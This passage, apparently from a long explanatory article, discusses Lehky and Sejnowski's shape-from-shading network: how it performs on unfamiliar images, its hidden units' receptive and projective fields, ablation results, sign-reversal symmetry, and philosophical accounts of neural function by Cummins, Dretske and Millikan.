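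Some lighting directions make errors unavoidable. If the lamp is on the line of sight, a bump and the matching bowl have identical images, since the image of the bump is the same after a half-turn. If the lamp is close to the line of sight, the images differ only slightly. Assuming that light comes from above also helps little when the lamp is almost directly to the left or right of the surface. Measured anticlockwise from the right, a bump lit from 5 degrees has the same image as a bowl lit from 185 degrees, which the assumption rules out. But the assumption allows a bowl lit from 175 degrees, whose image differs from the bump's only as much as if the lamp had moved 10 degrees. The image shows most clearly whether the surface is a bump or a bowl when the lamp is well above the surface and well away from the line of sight.

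### Images unlike the training images

Lehky and Sejnowski also tested the trained network on images that broke the rules they had used to generate the training set.

| Change to the images | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Shadow edges | 0.78 |
| Highlights | 0.70 |
| Reflectance halved | 0.59 |
| Ellipsoids in place of paraboloids | 0.58 |
| Matched texture noise | 0.37 |

Shadow edges disrupted the network least. Its training images contained no sharp boundaries, but it could still use much of the shading in images that did. Highlights, the bright spots on shiny surfaces, violate the assumption of a matte surface because their position depends on the viewer as well as the lamp. A small highlight also strongly activates the ON units beneath it.

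The result for halved reflectance shows a weakness in the input layer. Reflectance is the share of incoming light that a surface sends back, so halving it halves the brightness at every point and the response of every input unit. The response near the centre of a surface depends on the squares of the curvatures, so a surface with half the reflectance gives the same central response as a brighter one whose curvatures are both smaller by a factor of 1.41. For example, a dark surface with curvatures of 4.2 and 10.8 would produce roughly the central response of a light one with curvatures of 3.0 and 7.6. The retina adapts to the general level of light, but the model's input units did not, and the hidden units' thresholds were fixed at values that suited the training images.

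Ellipsoids are surfaces shaped like eggs or rugby balls. An ellipsoid can have the same curvatures as a paraboloid at its centre, but it steepens faster away from the centre and ends at a rim. On a ball of radius $R$, the slope is 0.75 at a distance of $0.6R$ from the centre and 2.06 at $0.9R$, compared with 0.6 and 0.9 on the matching paraboloid. The drop to 0.58 suggests that the relationship the network learned between shading and curvature depends considerably on the one family of surfaces it was trained on. The 0.58 is lower than the 0.66 that knowing only the sign would give on the example surface.

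Texture noise is random variation in how light or dark the surface itself is. It is difficult for any method that relies on shading alone, because a dark patch of paint and a patch that faces away from the lamp can have the same brightness. People can tell the two apart using outlines and the surrounding scene, which the network did not have.

### Did the network need its hidden layer?

The number of hidden units mattered little. Lehky and Sejnowski estimated in 1987 that the network needed about 20, but in 1990 they lowered the estimate after finding no gain beyond about 12. The program calculates all 24 target values from two curvatures and an angle, so the output layer is highly redundant and a few hidden units can supply most of the information it needs.

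Lehky and Sejnowski also trained a network with only excitatory weights in one layer of connections, but the 1990 text is inconsistent about which layer this was. Restricting the incoming weights would make the model more realistic, because geniculate cells excite their targets in the cortex. It need not prevent oriented fields from forming, since excitation from an OFF unit can partly replace inhibition from the ON unit at the same point. Restricting the outgoing weights would matter more for the projective fields. The sign unit described above inhibits the convex rows, and with only excitatory weights it would have to excite the concave rows instead.

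A network with no hidden layer, whose input units connected directly to its output units, performed nearly as well as a network with a hidden layer and about the same number of connections. Connecting 122 inputs directly to 24 outputs takes 2,928 weights. Each hidden unit adds 146 weights, so a network with 20 hidden units has 2,920.

The result means that most of the task needs only one weighted sum of the image for each output unit, followed by the S-curve. A hidden layer can do much more than this in principle, because its own S-curves let a network represent relationships that no weighted sum can capture. If the hidden units stay on the nearly straight middle part of their curves, however, that advantage disappears. Let $u_{jk}$ be the weight from input unit $k$ to hidden unit $j$, let $v_{ij}$ be the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output unit $i$, and let $b$ be the slope of the straight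 part. The effect of input $k$ on the total at output $i$ is then

$$b \sum_j v_{ij}\, u_{jk},$$

which a single direct weight could replace.

The comparison with the direct network does not support Churchland and Sejnowski's statement that the intermediate units "are needed to perform the transformation" as a claim about the task itself, at least at the accuracy the network reached. The hidden layer did reduce the number of connections. A network with twelve hidden units has 1,752, about 60 per cent as many as the direct network, and adding more hidden units brought no improvement.

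A network can recover curvature almost as well without any units between the geniculate input and the output, so the oriented hidden units are one workable solution among several. This also weakens one reason for taking them as a guide to the visual cortex. If recovering curvature required oriented hidden units, finding cells with oriented fields in the cortex would be some evidence that the cortex recovers curvature in this way. The argument about interpretation does not depend on hidden units being necessary, because in a network that has them, an orientation unit and a sign unit can have similar receptive fields and still affect the output differently.

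## Testing single units with bars of light and by removing them

Lehky and Sejnowski used the outgoing weights to explain what each hidden unit did. They also studied the units as a physiologist would, without relying on the connections, by probing them with bars of light, recording their activity over the whole training set, and removing them one at a time.

### Simulated recordings with bars

The simulated bars varied in position, orientation, width and length. The oriented hidden units behaved like simple cells, with separate regions where a bright bar raised or lowered their activity.

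The output units behaved like end-stopped complex cells. Each one responded best to a particular orientation, and a bar at that orientation had the same effect wherever it lay in the field. Making the bar too long strongly reduced the response. Sejnowski and Lehky explained that the bar's position did not affect the response because each output unit receives input from hidden units that respond best to the same orientation but have their excitatory and inhibitory strips in different places.

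Suppose two such hidden units excite the same output unit equally, and each has a bias of −2. With no bar, each has an activity of 0.12, so the sum is 0.24. A bar on the left adds 4 to one unit's total and subtracts 4 from the other's, so their activities are 0.88 and almost 0. A bar on the right does the reverse, so the sum is 0.88 either way. A stimulus ten times fainter changes the totals by only 0.4. The sum is then 0.25, barely more than with no bar, because the rise in one unit nearly cancels the fall in the other. The response at every position therefore depends on stimuli strong enough to reach the bend in the S-curve, and faint shading may hardly produce it.

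A receptive field read from a unit's weights can differ from one mapped by its responses. For a hidden unit the two agree closely, because the unit takes a single weighted sum of the input activities, and passing that sum through the S-curve doesn't change the order of its responses to different images. An output unit has no direct weights from the input layer, so its field has to be mapped from responses, and the map depends on the stimuli used.

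Physiologists face the same problem in the cortex. *Predicting responses of nonlinear neurons in monkey striate cortex to complex patterns* (Lehky, Sejnowski and Desimone, 1992) noted that the overwhelming majority of neurons in the primate visual cortex are nonlinear, which limits methods that assume effects add up. The researchers therefore recorded the responses of complex cells to hundreds of images, from bars to complex patterns. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) makes a related criticism of tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against one property of a simple stimulus. Tuning curves are intuitive but have limited power to predict responses to other stimuli.

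### Why the strongest stimulus need not be the relevant one

The units responded more strongly to bars than to any surface in the training set. Much of the reason lies in the input layer, whose units respond to changes in the gradient of brightness. A bar has abrupt changes and a smooth surface has gradual ones. Take the centre-surround field from the earlier formula and place a long bright bar of half-width $a$ over its middle, on a dark background. The ON unit's response is

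$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma a\, e^{-a^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which is largest when $a = \sigma$, at about $1.52\sigma^2$. A round bump with curvature $\kappa$, lit from the line of sight and equally bright at its centre, gives about $2\pi\kappa^2\sigma^4$. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of the bump's radius of curvature, the response to the bump is about 4 per cent of the response to the bar.

For a fixed sum of squared input activities, a hidden unit receives the largest total input when the input pattern is proportional to its incoming weights. Its best stimulus is therefore a copy of its receptive field, which for a field made of parallel strips is something like a bar or an edge. The outgoing weights do not affect this result, so an orientation unit and a sign unit with identical incoming weights would have the same best stimulus.

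Suppose a sign unit has an activity of 0.2 to 0.4 for bumps, 0.6 to 0.8 for bowls and 0.95 for a bar. The output layer uses the difference in activity between bumps and bowls. The bar lies outside the range covered in training, and the high activity it causes does not mean that the unit's function is to detect bars.

*Face neurons and super-normal stimuli* (Bhalla, 2022) discusses the network alongside a well-known parallel from animal behaviour. Herring-gull chicks peck at the red dot on a parent's bill. Niko Tinbergen found that they peck even more vigorously at a stick with an exaggerated red dot, although the pecking serves to get food from a parent.

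Bhalla treats the network as an early warning against naming cells after the stimuli they prefer, but overstates the original argument. Bhalla describes the task as deciding whether an object is convex or concave, and attributes to Sejnowski the view that orientation selectivity was "just an epiphenomenon". But the network's orientation units relied on that selectivity to signal the axes of the surface. Lehky and Sejnowski made the narrower claim that a neuron's function is difficult to deduce from its receptive field alone.

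Bhalla mainly discusses an experiment on "face neurons", cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fire more to faces than to other objects. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes using a program called XDream to search for images that made such cells fire even more. The program generates images, measures how strongly a neuron fires to each, and uses the results to alter the next batch. One neuron fired at an average of 26 spikes per second above background to human faces and 64 to the final batch of evolved images. Across the face neurons, the evolved images were about as effective as real faces.

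When Bardon and colleagues asked people to describe images evolved from face neurons in one word, 14 per cent of the answers were "monkey" and only 4 per cent were "face". The researchers concluded that the neurons respond to visual features that tend to occur in faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reported a similar result for photographs of objects in which people see faces. The cells responded mainly to individual parts, which did not need to be arranged like a face.

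These results count against the idea that the neurons respond only to faces, but they leave open what later stages do with the signal. Monkeys do not come across XDream's images in ordinary life, so if the cells that receive the signal use it as evidence of a face, it can serve that purpose well, much as the chick's pecking serves its own. Finding a better stimulus than a face corrects the description of what drives the cell, but finding out what the cell contributes also requires looking at its effects.

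The peak of a cell's response can be misleading even when the stimuli are of the right kind. *Encoding of 3D physical dimensions by face-selective cortical neurons* describes 87 neurons tested with faces of different physical sizes. Of these, 58 responded most to the smallest or the largest size, and only 5 to the real size of a macaque's face. Monkeys rarely see very large heads, so cells that prefer them would be of little use as detectors of such heads. But a cell whose firing rises steadily with size and another whose firing falls could together indicate the size of an ordinary head.

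How much the peak matters depends partly on noise, the variation in a neuron's response when the same stimulus is repeated. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, calculated how much a neuron's response reveals about each stimulus. For a typical bell-shaped tuning curve with little noise, the neuron was most informative about stimuli 37 degrees to either side of its preferred one. The curve is steep there, so a small change in the stimulus clearly changes the firing, whereas at the peak the curve is flat. With four times as much noise, small differences in firing became unreliable, and the neuron was most informative about its preferred stimulus.

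Units in the shape-from-shading network have no noise, so small differences in their activity are perfectly reliable. The same may not be true of real neurons. Butts and Goldman found that an orientation-tuned neuron in the primary visual cortex with an average firing rate was in the noisy range, where the peak of its tuning curve is most informative. The network is therefore a stronger argument against inferring function from peak responses for artificial units than for cortical cells. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, add that population size also matters, and that neither a high firing rate nor a steep slope guarantees that a neuron represents a stimulus well.

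### Parameter filters and feature detectors

In the second test, Lehky and Sejnowski recorded each hidden unit's activity for all 2,000 training images and plotted how often each level occurred. The histograms for the orientation and magnitude units had a single hump. They called these units *parameter filters* because their activity varied by degrees. The histograms for the sign units had two humps, one at low activity and one at high activity. They called these units *feature detectors* because each was usually either on or off.

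The distinction reflects a real difference in the signals that units pass on, but the number of humps depends on the choice of images as well as on the unit's role. The training set contained bumps and bowls but no saddles, so the sign of the curvature had only two possible values, while orientation could take any value. A set with many saddles and nearly flat surfaces might fill in the gap between a sign unit's two humps without any change in the unit's weights.

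The S-curve also affects the shape of a unit's activity histogram. Suppose a unit has a bias of zero and its totals over the 2,000 images follow a bell curve centred on zero. The histogram of its activities has one hump if the variance of the totals is below 2 and two humps if it is above 2. With a standard deviation of 1, there is one hump, at an activity of 0.5. Doubling every incoming weight raises the standard deviation to 2 and the variance to 4, and the histogram then has humps near 0.02 and 0.98. The unit still ranks all the images in the same order, but by this criterion the larger weights have changed it from a parameter filter to a feature detector.

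"Feature detector" also suggests a selective unit, one that responds to only a few things. A sign unit that is on for half the images is not selective in that sense. Lehky, Sejnowski and Desimone (2005), in *Selectivity and sparseness in the responses of striate complex cells*, later measured selectivity by the overall shape of a cell's response distribution, using its entropy or its *kurtosis*. Kurtosis is high when a few responses lie far from the average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a unit that is fully on for one image in a hundred and off for the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A unit that is fully on for half the images and off for the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. By this measure, a sign unit becomes less selective as it gets closer to a perfect switch between bumps and bowls.

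The histograms have one advantage over the bars because they use the kind of image the network was built to handle. A physiologist who looked at which images fell under each of a sign unit's humps would probably notice that one group was mostly bumps and the other mostly bowls. The unit's role is hard to see in its responses to bars, but someone who happened to choose the right stimuli might find it.

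### Removing one unit at a time

Lehky and Sejnowski also removed single hidden units from the trained network, a procedure called *ablation*, and measured how far the correlation between the network's outputs and the correct ones fell. The correlation started at about 0.88. Removing an orientation unit or a magnitude unit lowered it by 0.03 on average, and removing a sign unit lowered it by 0.16.

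The difference fits the distinction between filters and detectors. Several orientation units with overlapping preferences contribute to the same estimate, so removing one makes the estimate slightly worse. Removing a sign unit can make the output layer represent a bump and a bowl at once.

Part of the difference, however, comes from how errors affect the correlation. The table gives the correlation for an output pattern that is correct except for one missing property, using the same surface (curvatures of 4.2 and 10.8 per degree) and the same assumed tuning of the output units.

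| Property missing from the output | Correlation with the correct pattern |
|---|---|
| Sign (convex and concave rows equally active) | 0.53 |
| Orientation (all columns equally active) | 0.72 |
| Relative size (smaller and larger rows equally active) | 0.93 |

Losing the sign of the curvatures lowers the score far more than losing their relative size, regardless of the hidden units' properties. The score might fall only a little even if the network lost all its magnitude units, so the small effect of removing one is weak evidence that the unit does little.

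Redundancy also makes the effect of a single removal hard to interpret. If two units carry the same signal and either is enough, the signal is lost only when both are removed, so someone who tested them singly would conclude that neither mattered. Butts and Goldman modelled four wind-sensitive neurons in the cricket, whose preferred wind directions are 90 degrees apart, and calculated how much information the group lost when they removed one neuron. At the noise level measured in the animal, the loss was small for winds from the neuron's own preferred direction, because its neighbours already supplied much of the same information. When they made the noise five times as strong, the loss was greatest for that direction. A neuron's apparent contribution therefore depends on its neighbours and the noise as well as its own tuning.

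Removing a unit can also exaggerate its importance. Suppose a sign unit has a weight of −4 onto the convex output units and an average activity of 0.5. On average it lowers their total input by 2, and their thresholds adjusted to this during training. Removing it raises their average total input by 2, so some of the damage comes from thresholds that no longer suit the network. Holding the unit at its average activity would avoid that shift, because it removes the information the unit carries but keeps its average effect.

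Sejnowski and Lehky needed only about 20 hidden units for the best performance, even by the higher of their two estimates, from 1987, so a network trained from the start with 26 units should do as well as one with 27. The loss of 0.16 therefore measures how much one trained network relied on a particular unit. It does not mean that the task needs 27 units, because a network trained without that unit would have divided its function among the others.

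## Does a unit's function lie in its outgoing connections?

Lehky and Sejnowski offered their network as a lesson about neurons in general. If a unit's *function* is its contribution to the work of the whole network, such as supplying the sign of the curvature, the lesson could be any of four claims:

- The receptive field alone is not enough to tell a unit's function.
- You need the projective field as well.
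- The two fields together are enough.
- The projective field fixes the function by itself.

### What the researchers asserted

The abstract of the *Nature* report supports only the first two claims. In it, Lehky and Sejnowski wrote that their study illustrates the difficulty of deducing function "solely" from receptive fields, and that it is "also important to consider" a neuron's connections with later stages. A year earlier, Sejnowski and Lehky had made the second point more strongly, writing that the function of a hidden unit became clear only once they examined its outputs.

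Sejnowski and Lehky explained in their 1987 chapter that they inferred each unit's function from its outgoing weights and from their knowledge of the output layer's coding scheme. That scheme belongs to neither the receptive field nor the projective field, which suggests that the two fields together are not enough to establish a unit's function, although the report's subtitle, "neural function arises from both receptive and projective fields", could be read as saying they are. For example, a sign unit might have strong negative weights onto twelve output units, but nobody could connect it with bumps without knowing that those units stand for convex surfaces.

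The same passage leaves out the incoming weights, so it comes close to claiming that the projective field alone determines a unit's function. The philosopher Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski likewise wrote in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* that the projective field provides the information needed to interpret a unit's role. But they had just written that function appears when the outputs are "also examined", which assumes that the inputs have already been examined.

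A unit's projective field alone does not determine its function. Suppose a unit has the outgoing weights of a sign unit but a round receptive field in the middle of the window. Such a unit would respond equally to a centred bump and its matching bowl, so it would inhibit the convex rows by the same amount for both and could not signal the sign of the curvature.

### The argument step by step

The edge-detector reading rests on inferring a cell's function from its responses. Churchland and Sejnowski called this the "receptive-field-to-function inference rule". They found the rule intuitively very plausible and thought that any attempt to understand neural representation had to start from such response data, but they objected that many functions are consistent with the same responses.

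The network is the counterexample, because its oriented hidden units help estimate curvature in images that contain no boundaries. A unit can therefore have the receptive field of a simple cell without being a boundary detector. Churchland and Sejnowski concluded that the rule is "untenable".

A single counterexample refutes a rule that is meant to hold without exception. But most physiologists probably treated this one as a rule of thumb, so it matters how often cells with other functions have oriented fields. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of boundary detectors have oriented fields, but only 10 per cent of other cells. Finding an oriented field then multiplies the odds that the cell is a boundary detector by 9.5, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 90 per cent. If 80 per cent of other cells also have oriented fields, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.2,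 and the probability to 54 per cent.

The network is evidence that the second figure may be closer to the truth, because training on a task without boundaries produced mostly oriented units. It doesn't show that simple cells compute curvature. Churchland and Sejnowski mentioned texture as another surface property these cells might help measure.

Showing that a unit's receptive field is a weak guide to its function does not by itself show that the projective field is needed, because other kinds of evidence might reveal the function. Sejnowski and Lehky argued for the projective field on the grounds that the outgoing weights, read with the output code, did reveal what the units were for. Their claim that *only* the outputs revealed this looks too strong for the sign units. The histograms of activity suggested that someone who recorded a sign unit's responses to enough curved surfaces could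 discover that it separates bumps from bowls.

That discovery would still not establish the unit's function. A hidden unit might separate bumps from bowls just as well if all its outgoing weights were zero, but it would contribute nothing to the network's output. A unit's inputs and the kinds of image it receives determine what its activity is evidence of, and a complete record of its responses would settle this. The effect of that activity depends on where it goes, so the need to look at the outputs almost follows from the meaning of the word "function". Lehky and Sejnowski's criticism applies to physiologists who establish what a unit's activity is evidence of and then report this as its function.

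### Two units with the same receptive field

A pair of hidden units with the same receptive field and different projective fields would best demonstrate Sejnowski and Lehky's point, but they did not identify one. In 1987 they singled out five units by their place in the weight diagram. Three illustrate the different kinds of outgoing pattern, and one of these has a round receptive field. The other two form a pair that illustrates almost the opposite case. They prefer the same orientation but have their excitatory and inhibitory strips in different places, and units like these converge on the same output unit.

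The diagram therefore supports a claim about classes of unit. Orientation units and sign units both commonly have oriented fields, so knowing that a unit's field is oriented is not enough to identify its class. To look for closer matches, you could compare the incoming weights of all 351 pairs of the 27 units, then compare the outgoing weights of the most similar pairs.

An exact match is less interesting than it sounds. Suppose hidden units 1 and 2 have identical incoming weights and identical thresholds. Their activities are then equal for every image, so call both of them $s$. If $v_{i1}$ and $v_{i2}$ are their weights onto output unit $i$, their combined effect on that unit is

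$$v_{i1}\,s + v_{i2}\,s = (v_{i1} + v_{i2})\,s.$$

One hidden unit with the summed weights would have exactly the same effect on the output units. The table applies this to the orientation unit and the sign unit from the earlier example, using their weights onto four of the output units.

| Output unit | Orientation unit | Sign unit | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, 30° | +1 | −4 | −3 | +5 |
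| Convex, 120° | −1 | −4 | −5 | +3 |
| Concave, 30° | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Concave, 120° | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If these two units had identical incoming weights, the network would behave as if it had one unit with the outgoing weights in the "Sum" column. Dividing that column between the two units in some other way, such as giving each half, would not change the network's behaviour. So its behaviour gives no reason to say that one unit handles orientation and the other handles sign.

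Training tends to separate two hidden units that have the same incoming weights but different outgoing weights. A hidden unit's error signal depends on its outgoing weights, so the two units generally receive different corrections and their incoming weights drift apart. An exact match could last only if the output errors were within the margin or the corrections happened to agree.

Units with *nearly* the same receptive field are more realistic. Let their activities be $s_1$ and $s_2$. Simple rearrangement gives

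$$v_{i1}s_1 + v_{i2}s_2 = (v_{i1}+v_{i2})\,\frac{s_1+s_2}{2} + (v_{i1}-v_{i2})\,\frac{s_1-s_2}{2}.$$

Suppose the orientation unit has an activity of 0.65 and the sign unit 0.60 for a certain bump, and the values are reversed for the matching bowl. The average is 0.625 for both surfaces, so only the second term can distinguish them. The input to the first output unit in the table is −1.75 for the bump and −2.00 for the bowl, and this gap of 0.25 comes entirely from the 0.05 difference between the two activities.

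A physiologist mapping these two units with spots of light might describe their receptive fields as the same. Their projective fields would differ, but the units could affect the output differently only because of the small differences in their receptive fields that the physiologist had ignored. Firing in the cortex varies from trial to trial, which could easily hide differences that small. The claim that a receptive field is not enough to show a unit's function is therefore safest when applied to the rough descriptions physiologists use, such as "oriented, excitatory centre, inhibitory flanks".

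The claim also holds across different networks. If we copy a hidden unit and its incoming weights into a second network trained to find the edges of painted patches, the unit keeps its receptive field, but its activity contributes to a different result.

### Reversing the signs

Neither field has a meaningful sign by itself. The usual S-curve has the property that the activity for a total of $-t$ is 1 minus the activity for a total of $t$. Take a hidden unit with activity $s$ and reverse the signs of all its incoming weights and of its bias. Its activity becomes $1 - s$ for every image. Now reverse its outgoing weights as well. Its effect on output unit $i$ changes from $v_i s$ to

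$$-v_i\,(1-s) = v_i s - v_i.$$

The new effect differs from the old one by the constant $v_i$. Adding $v_i$ to the bias of each output unit cancels the difference, so the network gives the same output as before for every image.

For example, a sign unit might be active for bowls and have a weight of −4 onto the convex rows, which then receive 0 from it for a bump and −4 for a bowl. The reversed unit is active for bumps and has a weight of +4, and the bias of every output unit in the convex rows is lower by 4. The total is +4 − 4 = 0 for a bump and 0 − 4 = −4 for a bowl, as before. There is therefore no fact about whether the network contains a "bowl detector" or a "bump detector", because the incoming and outgoing signs have meaning only in combination.

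Each of the 27 hidden units can be in its original or reversed version, so $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, networks look different in a weight diagram but behave identically. Anyone comparing the units of two networks should treat a unit and its reversed version as the same.

The reversal is harmless only because the S-curve is symmetrical and a model unit can excite some targets while inhibiting others. Most cortical neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, so reversing one would mean replacing it with a different type of cell. A real neuron also uses much more energy when it fires than when it is silent.

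The mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a network of this kind has one hidden layer, no idle units and no units that could be merged, its output over all possible inputs determines its weights, except for sign reversals and the order of the units. The weights are therefore less arbitrary than the freedom to reverse signs might suggest. But the proof depends on knowing the output for every possible input, and images of smoothly shaded surfaces, the only inputs this network receives, are a small part of that range.

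### Outputs whose meaning the designers chose

One objection to reading a unit's function from its outgoing weights is that the network's designers had already decided what the outputs meant. A hidden unit counts as a sign unit because it inhibits the convex rows, and those rows stand for convexity because Lehky and Sejnowski's program calculated their ideal activities from convex surfaces. In the brain nobody has labelled the next stage, so a physiologist who follows a simple cell's connections forward reaches another cell whose function is also unknown.

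The labels served only to train the network. After training, the output units responded systematically to the curvature of surfaces new to the network. If the labels were lost, an observer could rediscover the code by showing the network surfaces of known shape and recording the outputs. But the observer would then be using the output units' receptive fields to interpret the hidden units' projective fields. In that case, the projective field adds to the receptive-field method that Lehky and Sejnowski criticised but still depends on it at the last stage.

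A unit's receptive and projective fields are not enough to determine its function, which also depends on the surroundings in which the network works. A bump lit from above produces the same image as a bowl lit from below. If the trained network were moved, with every weight unchanged, to a world where light always comes from below, it would classify bowls as bumps and bumps as bowls. Activity in the "convex" rows would then reliably indicate a *concave* surface, even though the receptive fields, the projective fields and all the connections between layers were the same as before.

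In animals, the chain of questions could stop at movement, because nervous systems eventually move muscles. In *A Critique of Pure Vision* (1994), Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski argued that vision evolved to improve the control of movement, and that the visual system is organised as it is because this helped animals to feed, flee, fight and reproduce. They criticised the idea that the visual system builds a complete replica of the scene before passing it on for use. They also questioned what they called the "Doctrine of the Receptive Field", although they acknowledged that it had been enormously fruitful. On this view, an observer can check the effects of the later stages without any labels. If a signal makes an animal reach around a bump instead of into a hollow, the signal is about convexity regardless of anyone's coding scheme.

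However, the same chapter makes the projective field harder to define. Churchland and colleagues argued that the visual system is not a one-way sequence of stages, because the brain also has connections running back from higher areas to lower ones. The shape-from-shading network has the one-way form they criticised, so it is obvious which of its stages is later.

One of their examples shows how much a signal's effect can depend on what else is happening. When a dot blinks on and off beside a shaded square, viewers see it blink. In unpublished observations by Ramachandran and two colleagues, viewers also heard a tone in the left ear when the dot appeared and one in the right ear when it disappeared, and they saw the dot move behind the square. The visual input was the same with and without the tones, so the sound altered its effect on perception. If the brain works this way, you would have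 to specify the conditions under which you measured a cell's effects.

### Several targets, groups of units and opaque circuits

Each hidden unit's 24 outgoing weights all lead to a single output layer with one task. A cortical neuron can have more than 10,000 output connections, according to Churchland and Sejnowski, and they may lead to several areas. If the hidden layer also fed a second output layer that estimated the texture of the surface, a unit might supply the sign of the curvature to one layer and a measure of roughness to the other. The unit would then have two projective fields, and a single phrase could not describe its function.

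A unit with two roles is a problem for anyone who expects every cell to have one function. The idea of a projective field can accommodate such a unit, since its effects on each target are still definite. Finding that it has two roles is also a discovery about the circuit, one that could not be made from the unit's receptive field. Sejnowski and Lehky described their network as a small part of a much more complex system that uses many cues, so they had reason to expect that real cells of this kind would have other targets.

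The idea that a unit's function lies in its outgoing connections has a more serious problem if the roles belong to groups of units, and the rearranged formula for two units shows how this can happen. As long as the hidden units stay on the nearly straight part of their S-curves, you can replace the orientation unit and the sign unit with two new ones. The first has the average of their incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are in the "Sum" column of the table. The second has half the difference of their incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are in the "Difference" column. The output is almost the same, apart from constants that the thresholds can absorb. But the new units' outgoing weights mix orientation and sign, and neither unit clearly belongs to one of Lehky and Sejnowski's types.

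Many such replacements are possible, and the network would perform its task almost equally well with any of them. The pair of units supplies orientation and sign in every case, but how the two divide the work depends on how training happened to arrange the weights. Since a network with no hidden layer performed almost as well, the hidden units may often operate on the straight part of their response curve. Lehky and Sejnowski nevertheless found the same three types in every run, so something in the training favoured units with fairly distinct roles. Their warning that combinations of units might carry information invisible in single units applies to whatever training left mixed across units.

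In NETtalk, a text-to-speech network, the code belongs mostly to groups of hidden units. On average, about 15 of its 80 hidden units were highly active for each of the 79 letter-sound pairings, so an average unit was highly active for roughly 15 pairings. Each output unit stood for a feature of a speech sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, so you could read every hidden unit's projective field from its weights. The weights would show which features the unit promotes or suppresses, but most units would not correspond to a particular letter or sound. Vowels and consonants separated in an orderly way only when the researchers compared patterns across the whole layer. Churchland and Sejnowski took this to suggest that single neurons code information only "relative to other neurons in small groups or assemblies".

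Lehky and Sejnowski's paper claims that a unit's projective field reveals its function, but also that the properties of the system can't be understood at the level of single units. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true if a unit's function is something modest, such as pushing the output towards "concave", and explaining how the network recovers curvature requires considering all the units together. Their three types of unit would then describe the parts of the mechanism without fully explaining why it works.

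Even complete knowledge of both fields for every unit may leave a network hard to understand. NETtalk had 309 units and 18,629 adjustable weights, and its makers could read every weight and measure every unit's activity for any input. Churchland and Sejnowski reported that the measurements produced a "staggering amount of data" in which they then had to find some order. They called the faith that the answers will be obvious once every neuron's form, physiology and connections are known the "Neurobiologists' Dream". Sejnowski and Lehky made a related point about invertebrates, whose circuits physiologists had mapped in detail. A wiring diagram was far from enough to specify what such a circuit does, because the electrical properties of each cell's membrane also matter.

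The shape-from-shading network avoided this difficulty because it was small and its output layer had a simple, known arrangement. The rows and columns corresponded to properties that already had names, so a pattern of weights that varied by row or column was easy to describe. The three types are partly a result of this arrangement. If the designers had shuffled the 24 output units at random before drawing the diagram, the same weights would have looked like noise until someone sorted the units again. To interpret a projective field, a person still needs to know which comparisons to make.

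### Philosophers on function and content

Churchland and Sejnowski (1992) gave the network its own section in *The Computational Brain*, "Shape from Shading: A Neurocomputational Study". It is in the chapter on how brains represent the world, straight after a discussion of coarse coding, the kind of distributed code that the network's output layer uses. The last topic before it is whether a neuron's selective tuning implies that the neuron codes for something by itself. The network therefore serves both as an example of population coding and as a warning against inferring what a single cell does from its tuning. Leibovic's (1997) review of the book in *Minds and Machines* listed only one reference, the *Nature* report on the network.

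Churchland and Sejnowski's 1990 paper offered NETtalk and the shape-from-shading network as working examples of representation without sentences or rules. They were arguing against many philosophers who held that thinking consists of manipulating sentence-like symbols according to rules, and that neuroscience therefore has little to contribute to explaining it. They compared the search for sentences in the head to the old theory that a sperm contains a miniature human. Defenders of that theory correctly saw that a baby's structure must come from some earlier structure, but they expected the earlier one to look like a baby. The edge-detector interpretation similarly assumes that a unit whose receptive field looks like an edge represents an edge.

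The claim about projective fields needs a more exact account of function than Churchland and Sejnowski gave. Robert Cummins had proposed one in "Functional Analysis" (1975). On his account, you explain how a system does something by breaking that ability down into simpler abilities of its parts, and a part's function is what it contributes to the ability you are explaining. The heart's function is to pump if you are explaining how blood carries food and oxygen around the body, but if you are explaining the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope, the heart contributes its beating noise.

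Cummins's account closely matches Lehky and Sejnowski's practice. They began with the network's ability to estimate curvature and used each unit's outgoing weights to work out what it contributed to that ability. The account also answers the objection about stipulated outputs, because function is always relative to some ability of the containing system and we needn't trace it any further.

A drawback of Cummins's account is that the person doing the explaining chooses which ability to explain. The output units respond to bars much as end-stopped complex cells do, and the hidden units make that response possible. Someone explaining that response would find that the hidden units' function is to detect bars at particular places. Cummins's account gives no reason to prefer curvature to bars, other than the investigator's interest. To say that the hidden units are *really* for curvature, you have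 to appeal to something else, and the obvious candidate is the network's training history.

On Fred Dretske's account in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that a surface is concave only if, given the signal, the surface is certain to be concave. No hidden unit strictly meets this standard, since a bump and a bowl produce almost the same image when the lamp is close to the line of sight. On this account, a unit's outgoing weights have no bearing on the information it carries, and two units with identical incoming weights always carry the same information. A physiologist who equates a cell's function with the information in its responses could cite this account in support of concentrating on receptive fields.

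In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske added a second condition, that an internal state must have acquired the *function* of indicating something to represent it. A state can acquire this function through learning, when it comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Back-propagation works in a comparable way, strengthening a hidden unit's weight onto an output unit when the hidden unit tends to be active on occasions when that output should be higher. The sign unit has strong weights onto the convex rows because its activity correlated with the sign of the curvature during training, so on this account its projective field results from its recruitment. In Dretske's simplest cases, learning recruits an indicator that already exists, whereas back-propagation also changes the incoming weights, so it shapes the indicator while recruiting it.

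Ruth Millikan argues that the systems that *use* a signal determine its content. The content comes from the conditions under which the users' response did its job in the past. In "Biosemantics" (1989), she gives the example of a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which sends other beavers into hiding. Hiding has been useful to beavers only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

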